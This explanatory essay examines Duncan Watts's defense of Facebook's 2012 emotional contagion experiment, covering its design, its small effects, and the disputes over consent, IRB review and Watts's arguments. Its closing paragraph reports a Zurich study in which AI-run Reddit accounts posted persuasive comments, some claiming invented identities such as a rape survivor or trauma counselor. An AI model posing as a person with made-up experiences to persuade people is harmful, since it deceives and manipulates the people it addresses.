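# Duncan Watts's defense of the 2014 Facebook emotional contagion experiment

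## What did Facebook's experiment do, and why did it cause an outcry?

Duncan Watts, a sociologist then at Microsoft Research, defended a Facebook experiment in a Guardian opinion article on July 7, 2014. For one week in January 2012, Facebook had changed the News Feeds (ranked lists of friends' posts) of 689,003 users without asking them first, to test emotional contagion, the spread of an emotional state from one person to another.

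Psychologists had already documented emotional contagion in the laboratory, but it was harder to establish whether emotions also spread through social networks. Researchers working with 20 years of data had found that moods cluster among people who know each other. Friends also share circumstances, though, which could produce the same pattern without anyone influencing anyone. In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) pointed out a different problem with the laboratory studies. Talking to a cheerful person is pleasant, so a better mood afterwards may come from the conversation and not from the other person's emotion. Facebook could avoid both problems by randomly varying which posts people saw.

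Adam Kramer worked on Facebook's data science team, Jeffrey Hancock was a professor at Cornell University, and Jamie Guillory was a graduate student there at the time. The feed they experimented on already showed users only roughly 300 of the 1,500 or so items waiting when they logged in, according to Goel (2014), in *Facebook Tinkers With Users' Emotions in News Feed Experiment, Stirring Outcry*. Facebook constantly adjusted this selection through A/B tests, which randomly give users different versions of a service and compare the results. In a public post that a mailing list reprinted as *Facebook's Mood Study* (2014), Kramer later wrote that the experiment was motivated by a common worry that friends' happy posts leave people feeling worse, and by a concern that friends' gloomy posts might keep people away from Facebook.

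### How the experiment worked

Facebook selected the participants at random, by user ID, from people who used the site in English. A program called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) classified their friends' posts. A post counted as positive if it contained at least one word from the program's positive list, and as negative if it contained at least one from the negative list. The program ran inside the feed's filtering system, so no researcher read any posts.

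Facebook ran two experiments in parallel, one withholding some positive posts from participants' feeds and the other withholding some negative posts. Each time a participant loaded the feed, every post of the relevant kind had a fixed chance of being left out of that view, between 10% and 90% depending on the participant's ID. Facebook added nothing to anyone's feed. A post withheld from one view could appear in an earlier or later one, and it stayed visible on the friend's own page. Private messages were unaffected.

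Each experiment needed its own control group. Withholding emotional posts also shortened people's feeds, which might by itself change what they wrote, so the controls had to lose the same number of posts, chosen at random. That number differed between the experiments because 46.8% of posts contained a positive word and only 22.4% a negative one. Withholding a tenth of the positive posts removes 4.68% of the feed, compared with 2.24% for the negative posts.

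By the same arithmetic, Facebook withheld about 42% of all posts from a given view for people assigned the maximum 90% chance of having each positive post omitted. That is hard to reconcile with Kramer's later description of "very minimally deprioritizing a small percentage of content".

About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted at least one status update that week. Kramer and colleagues calculated what percentage of the words each person wrote were positive and what percentage were negative, across 3 million posts and 122 million words in all. They compared each treated group with its control. The changes below are in percentage points, with the effect size (Cohen's d, the difference in standard deviations) in brackets.

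| Posts withheld from the feed | Change in users' positive words | Change in users' negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.1 (d = 0.02) | +0.04 (d = 0.001) |
| Negative | +0.06 (d = 0.008) | −0.07 (d = 0.02) |

Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.2 small, and the largest of these is a tenth of that. (The 0.001 looks like a misprint for 0.01. The other three values follow from the test statistics and the sample size, and the same formula gives 0.01 here. It hardly matters to the argument.)

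At the sample's overall rate of 3.6%, a user who wrote 1,000 words of status updates during the week would use about 36 positive words. If that user saw fewer positive posts from friends, the number would fall to about 35, and negative words would rise from 16 to 16.4. Few people write that much on Facebook in a week, though. The roughly 620,000 people who posted wrote 122 million words, or just under 200 each, so the average participant who saw fewer positive posts wrote about 0.2 fewer positive words than expected.

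Kramer and colleagues accepted that the effects were small but argued that they mattered at Facebook's scale. In early 2013, even the smallest would have amounted to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. They also found a larger effect that got less attention. People whose feeds lost positive posts wrote 3.3% fewer words overall, and those whose feeds lost negative posts wrote 0.3% fewer. This result may have been more useful to Facebook, which depends on people posting.

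### Did anyone feel different?

The experiment measured words, but Kramer and colleagues wrote about "emotional states" and "our own moods". Inferring people's emotions from their words is the weakest part of the paper.

The psychologist Tal Yarkoni, in *In defense of Facebook*, thought the outrage was misplaced, partly for this reason. Yarkoni compared the largest effect to a treatment that made American men a twentieth of an inch taller, and suggested that the results could occur without any change in mood. Someone about to post about a wonderful day at the beach might see that an acquaintance's father has just died and keep quiet out of tact, without feeling any sadder. Because the effects were so small, a few such decisions among many thousands of users would be enough to produce them.

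Kramer and colleagues had considered and rejected a related explanation, that people merely copy the words they see. Copying could explain why people who saw fewer positive posts wrote fewer positive words, but not why they wrote more negative ones. This reply is reasonable but rests on the weaker half of the results. The rise in positive words after negative posts disappeared has a t-statistic of 2.19, which corresponds to about a 3% probability of seeing a difference that large by chance, not the "less than 0.3%" in the published text. The reply also doesn't address Yarkoni's explanation, since tact works in both directions, and people who see less bad news feel freer to share good news.

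John Grohol, founder of the website Psych Central, criticized the study's software, LIWC, in an article that a counseling site excerpted as *Was Facebook Manipulating Us?*. Grohol argued that LIWC's makers designed it for texts of at least 400 words and that it cannot handle negation, so it finds a positive word in "I am not happy". Such errors average out in a long essay, but a status update may be one sentence long. This objection is stronger against the reading of any single post than against the comparison between groups. Facebook assigned people at random, so the software should have misread sentences about equally often in the treated and control groups. Such errors would normally blur a difference instead of creating one, though they do make it harder to know what the difference consists of.

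Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019) later tested the central assumption, that the emotion words in people's posts show how they feel, in *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window Into...*. They combined four studies in which young adults reported how they felt at moments throughout the day, and compared these reports with the participants' Facebook posts. The reports and the emotion words did not predict each other. When the researchers simulated much larger samples, they found significant relationships, but in three of six models these were in the opposite direction from the one expected. Human judges who read the same posts did track how participants felt, so the posts contained information about feelings that counting words missed.

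Settanni and Marengo (2015) provide some evidence on the other side. In *Sharing feelings online*, they studied 201 adult Facebook users in northern Italy and found that the more depressed or anxious ones expressed more negative emotion in their posts. But this compares different people on a fairly lasting condition, while the Facebook experiment needed a measure that changes when one person's mood changes within a week. Kross and colleagues' result is more relevant to that question. The safest reading of the 2012 experiment is that changing the feed had a small effect on what people wrote.

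### Consent and review

Informed consent is a person's agreement to take part in a study after being told what it involves. The law professor James Grimmelmann, quoted in *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments* (Puschmann and Bozdag, 2014), says researchers must at least describe the study, disclose foreseeable risks, name someone who can answer questions, and let people leave without penalty.

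A researcher at an American university who wants to experiment on people normally has the study reviewed first by an institutional review board (IRB). IRBs apply the Common Rule, the US regulation protecting people in federally funded research, which many universities apply more widely. Under the rule, an IRB can waive consent if the study carries only minimal risk, meaning no more than that of daily life or routine examinations, if the research would be impracticable otherwise, and if the waiver does not harm participants' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, the researchers must also inform participants afterwards. The American Psychological Association's code similarly requires psychologists who deceive participants to explain the deception by the end of data collection and let them withdraw their data. Meyer (2014), in *Everything We Know About Facebook's Secret Mood-Manipulation Experiment*,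 found no sign in Facebook's paper that the company had informed participants afterwards.

As a private company running its own study, Facebook did not have to follow the Common Rule. No IRB considered a waiver, and whether one would have granted it is disputed. It is hard to establish how Facebook reviewed the study internally. A spokesman told Meyer in June 2014 that the company had "a strong internal review process", while Kramer wrote that its practices had "come a long way" since early 2012, which implies that they were less developed then. Andrew Ledvina, a former Facebook data scientist, said in remarks that the NZ Herald carried from the Wall Street Journal, "There's no review process, per se." Ledvina joined in February 2012, a few weeks after the experiment ended, so his remark is evidence about the team's habits and not about this study.

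Cornell's IRB concluded that the project was outside its remit. In a statement on June 30, 2014, the university said the IRB had decided this because Facebook had conducted the research independently and Hancock had seen only results, never user data, so he was not "directly engaged in human research". The university limited the Cornell researchers' part to "initial discussions", work on the results and writing. As quoted in Relias Media's *Special Report*, the statement added that they took no part in data collection. But the paper credits all three authors with designing the research, which is harder to reconcile with this account. Helping to design an experiment on people seems to go beyond receiving a finished dataset, even if someone else runs the experiment.

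The journal's ethics check was also weak. Susan Fiske, the Princeton psychologist who edited the paper for the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), first told The Atlantic that the authors' local IRB had approved the study, apparently because Facebook alters News Feeds all the time. A day later she said the authors' letter had described Cornell's approval as covering a "pre-existing dataset". In effect, PNAS relied on Cornell, which relied on Facebook having run the experiment itself. Nobody at PNAS or Cornell had weighed the risks to users before the experiment began.

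Kramer and colleagues wrote that the study was consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy, and that users had given informed consent by accepting the policy when they opened their accounts. The version in force in January 2012 dated from September 2011. It listed purposes such as security, location features, measuring advertisements and suggesting friends. It did not list research, testing or analysis, according to *In re: Facebook (Psychological Study)* by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group.

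Facebook proposed a revised data use policy four months after the experiment. Its privacy chief, Erin Egan (2012), in *Enhancing Transparency In Our Data Use Policy*, presented the changes as added detail that the Irish data protection regulator had encouraged, so the timing may have been unrelated to the study. An archived copy from October 2012, Facebook's *Information we receive about you*, includes the new purpose of "internal operations, including troubleshooting, data analysis, testing, research and service improvement". When reporters noticed the dates in 2014, Facebook replied that it had always asked permission to use people's information to improve its services, regardless of the policy's wording, as Vincent (2014) reported in *Facebook added 'research' clause to user agreement 4 months after experiments began*. But even the later wording covers only what Facebook may do with information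 it receives, so users could not have learned from it that Facebook might hide friends' posts to see what happened.

### From publication to complaints

The paper drew little anger for almost four weeks, then a great deal over the last weekend of June. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* traces the outrage to the lack of any consent beyond the terms of service and the lack of meaningful outside review. The subject and the paper's wording surely added to it. "I wonder if Facebook KILLED anyone with their emotion manipulation stunt," the privacy activist Lauren Weinstein wrote on Twitter. Readers who saw the phrase "massive-scale emotional contagion" had little reason to guess that it described an effect of one word in a thousand.

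Grimmelmann kept a dated list of documents and commentary at The Laboratorium. Together with the other records, it gives this sequence for 2014:

- **June 2:** PNAS publishes the paper online. It appears in the issue of June 17.
- **June 28:** The Atlantic reports on the study, and criticism spreads.
- **June 29:** Kramer apologizes for "the way the paper described the research and any anxiety it caused".
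- **June 30:** Cornell explains why its IRB did not review the experiment. It also corrects an earlier press release that had named the US Army Research Office as a funder; the study had no external funding.
- **July 3:** EPIC complains to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The Washington Post reports that PNAS has raised its own concerns.
- **July 7:** The Guardian publishes Watts's article.
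- **July 9:** Senator Mark Warner writes to the FTC about the study.
- **July 17:** Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry send letters to the FTC, PNAS and the federal Office for Human Research Protections.

The journal did not retract the paper, but a notice by its editor-in-chief, Inder Verma (2014), *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, appeared in print on July 22. Verma wrote that obtaining consent and letting people opt out are best practice in most instances under the Common Rule. He noted that Facebook had no duty to follow the rule, and he stood by the decision to publish. But he called it "a matter of concern" that Facebook's data collection might not have been fully consistent with the principles of consent and opting out.

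EPIC went further and accused Facebook of deceiving its users. In its complaint, it alleged that Facebook had fed people's data into a separate algorithm without telling them they might be test subjects, and had shared user data with university researchers. Cornell's statement contradicts the claim about sharing data. EPIC also alleged that Facebook had breached an FTC privacy order, though by EPIC's own dating the order took effect in July 2012, six months after the experiment. Regulators in Ireland and Britain said they would question the company. Discover reported that the FTC would not say whether it was investigating.

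## What did Watts argue, and what did he concede?

Watts had a professional stake in the dispute. In July 2014 he was a principal researcher at Microsoft Research in New York, after four and a half years at Yahoo. In *Craft, Curiosity, and Knowledge*, an interview by Watts and Brandt (2026), he recalled leaving a tenured post at Columbia University because grants had dried up and few sociology applicants had the technical skills he needed. At Yahoo he helped build what he calls the first group in computational social science, the study of social behavior with large digital datasets, online experiments and computer models. When a new chief executive dismantled Yahoo's research lab, some of his colleagues went to Facebook, the company he later defended, and others to Microsoft and Google.

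He also had ties to Cornell, the university of two of the Facebook paper's authors. He earned his doctorate there in 1997, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2021), and held a visiting title as A.D. White Professor-at-Large. Microsoft Research's *Watts Named A.D. White Professor-at-Large at Cornell* says the program brings distinguished scholars, thinkers and artists to the university.

Stricter limits on experiments by companies would have directly affected Watts's own work. That doesn't make his argument wrong, and he was already defending research on people's digital records in 2006, when he was still at Columbia.

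### The Guardian article

The Guardian ran Watts's article under a headline containing the phrases "stop complaining" and "golden age". Neither phrase appears in his text, although Puschmann and Bozdag attribute the second to him. The central passages, which The New Atlantis quoted in a hostile reply, are more careful than the headline but still combative. Watts's argument is roughly as follows, though the numbering is not his and step 6 is implicit.

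1. New ways of studying people tend to alarm them. Watts's own study of university emails had provoked complaints in 2006, and he wrote that the Facebook study had approval under the same regulations.
2. Natural science went through something similar in the Romantic era, about 200 years ago. New technology allowed people to measure what nobody had measured before, and defenders of the status quo objected that data and experiments were untrustworthy or missed what really mattered. Then the new objects were distant galaxies, and now they are "networks of millions of people".
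3. So people can reasonably debate what the new methods show, but they should not treat human behavior as off limits to science.
4. Advertisers, marketers and politicians manipulate people all the time without their knowledge or consent, and people accept this as part of life.
5. The Facebook study differed only in that "the researchers were trying to understand the effect of that manipulation".
6. So anyone who tolerates everyday manipulation has no good reason to single out the study.
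7. Some manipulators ignore the consequences of what they do, some understand them but keep quiet, and some study them and publish the results. The public is better off with the last kind.
8. Companies and governments should therefore study the effects of "the decisions they're already making on our behalf", and publish what they find.
9. An outcry against a company that has published its findings could push companies into ignorance or secrecy.
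10. The public should therefore want "more and better science", conducted ethically by researchers who earn its trust.

The first three steps defend social science in general, and a reader could accept them and still think Facebook had behaved badly. Verma's notice in PNAS and EPIC's complaint concerned what Facebook had told its users and whether they had a choice, not whether scientists should study human behavior.

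The argument rests mainly on steps 4 to 9, which combine a moral claim, that the study was no worse than what people already put up with, with a prediction about how companies respond to criticism. The prediction doesn't depend on the moral claim, since someone who thinks the experiment was wrong might still worry that the outcry would lead companies to hide the next one. The case for studying and publishing effects applies equally to experiments on volunteers, so it doesn't by itself justify experimenting without consent.

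### The email study

As a parallel, Watts offered *Empirical Analysis of an Evolving Social Network*, a study he and Kossinets published in *Science* in January 2006. They obtained a year of email records for 43,553 students, faculty and staff at a large university to study how people form new relationships. This required following the same network over time, which earlier researchers had mostly done with small groups.

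The records included each message's time, sender and recipients, but not its content. Kossinets and Watts excluded mass mailings by dropping messages with more than four recipients, leaving 14,584,423 messages. They then combined the records with each person's age, gender, status, department and years at the university, and with complete class lists. Encrypted identifiers let them see that two people had taken the same class, but not who the people were or which class it was.

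The results were innocuous. Among students with no mutual acquaintance, two who shared a class were about 140 times more likely to start exchanging emails than two who did not. The network as a whole stayed fairly stable, though individuals' positions in it changed a great deal.

The article did not name the university. About two weeks later the technology magazine eWEEK identified it as Columbia and opened its story by saying that researchers had "dissected every e-mail sent by every Columbia student for a year". Only further down did readers learn that the researchers never had the text or subject lines. According to Watts, it had taken a full year of dealing with university officials and Columbia's IRB to get the data. The IRB concluded that nobody in the dataset could be identified and approved the research as a study of "secondary data", which does not require informed consent. (That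 was a confident conclusion about records combining age, gender and complete class lists, since an unusual combination can sometimes give a person away without a name.)

Columbia's student blog, Bwog, alleged, without giving evidence, that the university's computing office had sold the emails to the researchers, and joked that next time students would like their $10. Commenters were split. One thought the study was "clearly not a big deal". Another was reassured to learn that the researchers had removed the names and contents, but still felt that "someone should have asked us".

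In 2006, shortly before he moved to Yahoo, Watts told eWEEK that the trade-off between science and privacy was a real issue, but that people had more reason to worry about the data that Google, Yahoo, AOL and Amazon routinely collected and analyzed. His reply was close to step 4 of his later defense of Facebook in the Guardian, that people already put up with worse from others.

The email study has an obvious weakness as a parallel for the Facebook experiment. Kossinets and Watts only observed people at Columbia, who would have sent and received the same messages without the study, so the main risk was to privacy. But Facebook's researchers changed what users saw to find out whether it would change how they felt, so users had reason to ask what the experiment might have done to them.

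The claim that both studies had approval under the same regulations is also misleading. Columbia's IRB examined the email study before the researchers received the data. Cornell's IRB had decided that the Facebook project was outside its remit, and the university had said so publicly a week before Watts's article appeared. The decisions were similar in that each board treated its own researchers as analyzing existing data, but this was accurate only for the Columbia emails.

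### Why Watts wanted experiments

Three months before the Guardian article, Watts had explained why researchers should not only observe people, even though observation causes less trouble. In *Computational Social Science*, a presentation now in the Obama White House's online archive, Watts (2014) argued that a century of research had produced a great many theories about human behavior but no tested and cumulative body of knowledge. As a result, he said, business and government made little use of social science.

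Watts put much of the blame on what sociologists call the micro-macro problem. Markets, political parties and social movements emerge from many individuals influencing one another, so researchers have to observe the individuals, their connections and the whole population at the same time. Until recently this was difficult, and experiments on whole populations were even harder. He compared the new digital tools to a telescope that would let social scientists observe and a particle collider that would let them intervene.

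Kossinets and Watts's email study shows why observing people is often not enough to explain their behavior. It found that two students who both knew the same professor were less likely to get in touch with each other than two who both knew the same student. Kossinets and Watts suspected that this was because students with a mutual student friend also share activities outside class, but the professor's status might instead have put up a barrier between the students. The records did not show activities outside class, so more emails of the same kind would not settle which explanation was right.

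Data from commercial platforms are also "algorithmically confounded", as Watts put it. A platform recommends and ranks what people see, so a pattern that looks like friends influencing one another may come from the software. For example, if Facebook shows a cheerful person more cheerful posts, friends' moods will appear to match even if nobody has affected anybody. An experiment that varies the feed at random can separate the software's effect from the friends' influence.

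Watts's best-known experiment of this kind is Music Lab, which he published in Science in 2006 with Matthew Salganik and Peter Dodds. They wanted to know why hit songs are so much more successful than average songs and yet so hard to predict. Experts should be able to spot hits if those songs are just better than the rest. But if people choose partly based on what others have chosen, a small early lead can grow, and which song gets that lead may be a matter of luck.

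The researchers built a website where about 14,000 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. The site randomly assigned participants either to choose independently or to see how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. It divided the second group among eight separate "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero. The researchers ran the experiment twice, and the second time they strengthened the influence by listing the songs in order of popularity.

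The charts differed from world to world, whereas the same songs should have risen to the top in every world if success had depended only on quality. The best songs, judged by the choices of the independent group, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but those in between could end up almost anywhere. Popular songs were also more popular, and unpopular ones less so, when people could see one another's choices. The differences between the charts and the gap between popular and unpopular songs both grew when the researchers strengthened the social influence.

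Music Lab also shows why such experiments need so many people. Each world produced only one chart, so about 14,000 participants yielded 16 charts shaped by social influence. Researchers could not have answered the question with real sales data, however much they had, because the market runs only once and nobody can see which songs would have succeeded if it had started again.

Participants in Music Lab knew they were taking part in a study and gave informed consent. The experiment therefore supports Watts's claim that large online experiments can answer questions that observation can't, but not the view that researchers must run them on people who don't know about them. The setting was less realistic, though, because participants chose among unfamiliar songs on an unfamiliar site, guided by strangers' download counts. Years of friendship would be much harder to recreate on a website built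 for an experiment, so an existing social network is the natural place to study emotional contagion among friends.

Even in his presentation, Watts had considered asking people first. He suggested "opt-in panels", groups of people who agree to share their data, as one way to get better observations. He also envisaged permanent pools of 100,000 to 1 million people for online laboratory experiments, when the largest at the time used about 5,000 paid workers. The upper figure is more than the number of people in the Facebook experiment.

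### What he conceded

In the Guardian article, Watts conceded that new ways of understanding the world can be unsettling, that all research needs to be ethical, and that social scientists have "an obligation to earn and keep the public trust". He did not say there that Facebook's researchers had failed to meet that obligation.

Watts was more guarded in "Lessons Learned From the Facebook Study", which the Chronicle of Higher Education published two days after the Guardian article. Merriman (2014), in *Ethical Issues in the Employment of User-generated Content as Experimental Stimulus*, cites the piece for the point that informed consent and ethical oversight are both desirable in principle. Merriman treats this as common ground among people who otherwise disagreed about the study, and adds that both are difficult to achieve when research spans many kinds of institution.

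Watts's fullest concession came later, in a question-and-answer session for SJMR, an online forum for sociologists. He said the main problem with the experiment was that nobody had reviewed its ethics beforehand, "not that it was unethical". He called it "definitely human subjects' research" and said it should have been reviewed at the design stage, whether or not the law required this. He thought a university IRB would most likely have allowed it without informed consent, because the risk to users was minimal.

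Watts's account at the session differs substantially from the one in his Guardian article. In the article, he said the study had been approved under the same regulations as his own research. At the session, he said it had received no ethical review, though he thought the IRB would probably have approved it. The second account fits the record much better. It fits poorly with Puschmann and Bozdag's classification of Watts among researchers who want online experiments exempted from the ethical guidelines for laboratory studies, because by the time of the session, at least, he wanted company researchers to submit to review even where the rules did not require it.

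Watts's prediction that an IRB would have let the experiment proceed is plausible but incomplete. Minimal risk is only one of the conditions for a waiver of consent, and an IRB that granted a waiver might still have told Facebook to inform people afterwards. Puschmann and Bozdag report that Hancock himself came to favor informing users after a study and giving them a contact, such as the researchers or an ombudsman, though he thought it unrealistic to ask them to opt in to every online experiment.

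In the same answer, Watts argued that social scientists have a harder case to make than companies do. A company might one day promise to use people's data only in ways that benefit them personally. A researcher studying collective behavior can't promise this, because any benefit goes to society in the long run, and it is almost impossible to say what any one person will get out of it. Yet such studies need data from everyone. Watts concluded that researchers have to persuade the public that their work is valuable and that they can do it responsibly, although the risk that too many people would refuse could also be used as an argument for not asking permission. He called ethical review "the pragmatic thing" as well as the right one, because not everyone shared his view of the benefits.

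### Microsoft's own review

Watts added that Microsoft was "exploring setting up an ethics training and review system" for research on people. On July 14, 2014, a week after the Guardian article, his colleague, the anthropologist Mary Gray, chaired a session on the Facebook study at Microsoft Research's annual meeting with academics. More than 100 people attended, and Hancock was on the panel. Gray published the speakers' statements in *MSR Faculty Summit 2014 Ethics Panel Recap* (2014).

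Amy Bruckman of Georgia Tech took a position much like Watts's. She called the reaction to the Facebook study "out of proportion" and said that she had done research on internet users without their consent and would do it again. In 2003 her team had entered online chat rooms and, in some of them, announced that they were recording. When they invited people to opt in, almost nobody did, and users in many rooms threw the researchers out. Bruckman still considered her study ethical because the disturbance was small and the findings were useful.

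Christian Sandvig of the University of Michigan, a former IRB member, raised a problem with relying on minimal risk. He described a notorious study in which psychologists used a periscope to watch men at urinals, without their consent, to see how a stranger standing nearby affected them. The psychologists argued that the study harmed nobody and that the men would feel discomfort only if they were told about it. Sandvig objected that the psychologists had considered the wrong harm. He argued that people eventually find out and are angrier because the researchers hid the study, which damages the reputation of science. Sandvig was careful not to equate this study with the Facebook experiment. But his objection matters for Watts's hope of earning public trust, because an IRB that considers only the risk to each participant could approve a study that greatly reduces public trust in researchers.

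Microsoft did go on to build its review system, though accounts of the timing differ slightly. Microsoft Research says that its Ethics Review Program was formed in 2013, before the Facebook paper came out. After the controversy, Watts was still describing it as something the company was exploring, and a year later it was apparently still in testing. In *Disrupting IRB*, a talk given in July 2015, Tsai (2015) described a framework based on a survey of 358 research papers, and a submission system that her team had tried out with 14 users. Most likely, planning began in 2013 and the working system came later. If so, the project began before the outcry, which may still have added urgency.

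Gray, who later chaired the program for more than a decade, recalled in Research Ethics Reimagined's *Research and AI With Mary L. Gray* that several of the founders had a more practical reason for starting it: "we need this to publish". In 2017 Microsoft registered an IRB with the federal Office for Human Research Protections. The Berkman Klein Center at Harvard, where Gray is also affiliated, calls it the only federally registered board of its kind in the technology industry.

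The program covers Microsoft teams doing academic research. That would include a study like Facebook's, which its authors wrote up for a scientific journal. Its stated scope does not include A/B tests a company runs only to improve its products, and these are much closer to the everyday manipulation that Watts said people already accept.

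## How strong are the objections to Watts's argument?

Most critics of the experiment criticized Facebook and did not respond to Watts. Two replies discussed his Guardian article by name. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs attacked it in The New Atlantis, and Puschmann and Bozdag questioned its historical analogy. The lawyers and ethicists who debated consent wrote about the study in general, but their dispute matters more to Watts's argument than either reply.

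### Did Watts offer a false choice?

Jacobs complained that Watts had treated criticism of one company's study as hostility to science. This is partly fair, since much of Watts's article, which The Guardian (2014) headlined *Stop complaining about the Facebook study. It's a golden age for research*, defends social science in general. But Jacobs didn't mention that Watts agreed the study "could have been handled better" and that there were lessons to learn from it, though Watts didn't say what they were.

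Jacobs had a better objection to the choice Watts gave readers, between manipulators who ignore their effects, hide them or publish them. The manipulation continues in all three cases. Jacobs is right that people could try to reduce it, which makes the choice, as Watts posed it, a false one.

Nick Montfort, who writes about digital media, described one way of reducing it in *The Facepalm at the End of the Mind*, a blog post from July 13, 2014. The post doesn't mention Watts and is mostly a lament for the open Web. Montfort pointed out that people can follow one another through RSS, a free standard for news feeds, using software that runs on their own computers and that no single company controls. He also pointed out that the public knew about the experiment only because a journal had published it, which helps Watts's argument.

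The best reply to Jacobs is that a feed has to select posts somehow. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer observed in *How an IRB Could Have Legitimately Approved the Facebook Experiment* that Facebook could avoid filtering only by showing every friend's update in chronological order. Even a chronological feed would favor the friends who post most often. People who want less manipulation also need to know which of a company's choices affect them, and experiments can help establish that.

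This reply refutes the idea that a feed could influence no one, but it doesn't justify Watts's claim that the "only difference" between the study and everyday life was that the researchers wanted to understand the effect. The researchers withheld posts because of their emotional content, and Watts gave no evidence that the ordinary feed did the same. If it didn't, the experiment measured the effect of a new manipulation, not of a decision Facebook was "already making". James Grimmelmann, in *Ethical Culture Clashes in Social Media Research*, thought this was part of what disturbed people. Facebook adjusts feeds and feeds affect emotions, but adjusting a feed in order to affect emotions is more troubling than either fact alone.

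Watts's claim that "we all just accept" manipulation is weaker still. Yarkoni had made a similar claim, that most people realize companies constantly alter what they see, but he withdrew it in *In defense of In Defense of Facebook*, calling it "very clearly wrong". Puschmann and Bozdag cite research showing that most users had no precise idea of how Facebook selected posts for the News Feed, or didn't know that it selected them at all. People can't accept a practice they haven't heard of, and those who have heard of it may still dislike it. Christian Sandvig, the former IRB member, remarked that "Facebook manipulates the news feed all the time" works better as a criticism of Facebook than as a defense of the experiment.

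Puschmann and Bozdag object to the analogy with Romantic science on commercial grounds. Large online experiments teach companies how people behave and how to influence them, and the companies have a commercial interest in that influence. Astronomers had no such power over the galaxies they studied. The commercial interest doesn't make the findings false, and publication at least lets everyone else see them, but Watts's phrase "the pursuit of knowledge for knowledge's sake" is an odd description of research by a company that wanted to know whether gloomy posts drive users away.

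### Consent

Meyer made the most careful legal case for the study, starting from the Common Rule, which measures minimal risk against the risks of daily life. Facebook already changed its feed constantly, and elsewhere people encounter charity appeals and health warnings designed to frighten or sadden them. She thought an IRB could reasonably have concluded that the experiment added no more than minimal risk and that explaining it fully beforehand would have biased the results.

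Her argument on users' rights is weaker. She suggested that the experiment did not infringe those rights because users had agreed to let Facebook use their information for "research", but Facebook added that word to its policy four months after the experiment.

Her conclusion was also narrower than the title of her post suggests. An IRB could have required Facebook to tell users something about the study and let them decline, without revealing its purpose. She therefore thought the study qualified for altered consent "but not for a blanket waiver", and that Facebook should have informed the participants afterwards. She was Watts's strongest legal ally, but he later went further than she did, guessing that an IRB would most likely have let the study go ahead without informed consent.

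Watts's point about everyday manipulation carries most weight in the comparison with daily life, because that comparison is part of the regulation itself. But the comparison rewards bad behavior, because the more companies manipulate people, the more researchers may do to them without asking. Meyer conceded that there was "something to that lament", but she thought it perverse to let companies manipulate people freely and put up obstacles only when somebody tries to learn the effects and share them. She noted that IRBs prevent academics from studying fear appeals as intense as the ones the public routinely sees.

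Grimmelmann and his colleague Leslie Meltzer Henry made the case against Facebook in a University of Maryland letter to the FTC (2014). They accepted that the Common Rule did not bind Facebook directly, but treated it as the minimum standard for ethical research. By that standard, they argued, Facebook had neither consent nor proper review. They especially criticized Cornell's reasoning, arguing that if academics can design an experiment, leave a company to run it and then say they were not "engaged" in it, any university could escape the rules by outsourcing. By that reasoning, they wrote, the Stanford Prison Experiment would have passed if someone had run it "independently" at Facebook's headquarters nearby.

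What they asked for is surprisingly close to Meyer's position. They wanted Facebook to get informed consent, except where the Common Rule would allow a waiver or alteration, and then on the same conditions, such as telling people afterwards. Both sides therefore left room for an experiment like this one, and both thought Facebook owed its participants more than it gave them. (Clicking "Agree" on a website doesn't meet the Common Rule's requirements, as the Petrie-Flom Center's *Informed consent in social media research* (2014) also argued, in a post that doubted whether the study would have qualified for a waiver.)

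Grimmelmann and Henry also wrote to Maryland's attorney general. According to MediaPost, they argued that a 2002 state law requires researchers to obtain informed consent, and that Facebook had broken it. They made the same argument about OkCupid, a dating site that had deliberately given some users false compatibility scores. Techdirt, in *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board*, disputed their reading of the law, under which it would cover almost any company that studies its users to improve its service.

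Some ethicists take a stricter view than any of these lawyers. They hold that experiments on people always need independent review and informed consent, however valuable the research and however unlikely the harm. This rule would stop researchers from deciding for themselves that their own work is worth the risk. But it would also rule out discrimination audits, in which researchers send out matched applicants to see whether, say, landlords treat them differently. Researchers can't ask the landlords for consent first, because the audit fails if the landlords know about it.

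Facebook's failure to tell people afterwards is the hardest omission to defend, because telling them would have taken little effort and could not have biased an experiment that was already over. Puschmann and Bozdag report Mary Gray's suggestion that Facebook could have emailed participants the results, with a link to the happy and sad moments they had missed and an option to delete their data.

Consent from the participants would not have covered their friends, whose posts Facebook used as the experimental material. Merriman argues that people who write for friends have an interest in how researchers use what they write. The posts stayed visible on the friends' own pages, so most friends probably lost little, though a small average effect doesn't rule out a larger effect on some people.

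### Would review have been enough?

Watts eventually named the lack of ethical review as the main problem with the study. But review might have missed what upset people if, as Sandvig argued, people can suffer indignity without injury. He illustrated this with the psychologists' periscope. He told Gray's panel that researchers can't reliably predict what the public will find creepy, and can find out only by involving participants in designing the research.

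Asking people need not be difficult. Stuart Schechter and Cristian Bravo-Lillo surveyed people shortly after the controversy broke, and Grimmelmann and Henry cite the results. Of the respondents who had heard of the Facebook study, 57% said they would not want someone they cared about to be included. The publicity may have influenced those answers, but Facebook could have run a similar survey before the experiment.

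IRBs have other limits too. Amy Bruckman, who thought the reaction to Facebook was excessive, told the same panel about reviewing a conference paper whose ethics she found so offensive that she gave it the lowest score. The organizers replied that the authors' IRB had approved the study, so reviewers shouldn't judge its ethics. Bruckman disagreed, because boards reach different conclusions and somebody has to be able to correct mistakes.

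An experiment at the University of Zurich shows how little a review can settle. In 2024 and 2025, researchers there posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users invite others to argue them out of their opinions, to measure how persuasive the comments were. They told the moderators only afterwards. Some AI-run accounts claimed invented experiences, such as being a rape survivor or a trauma counselor.

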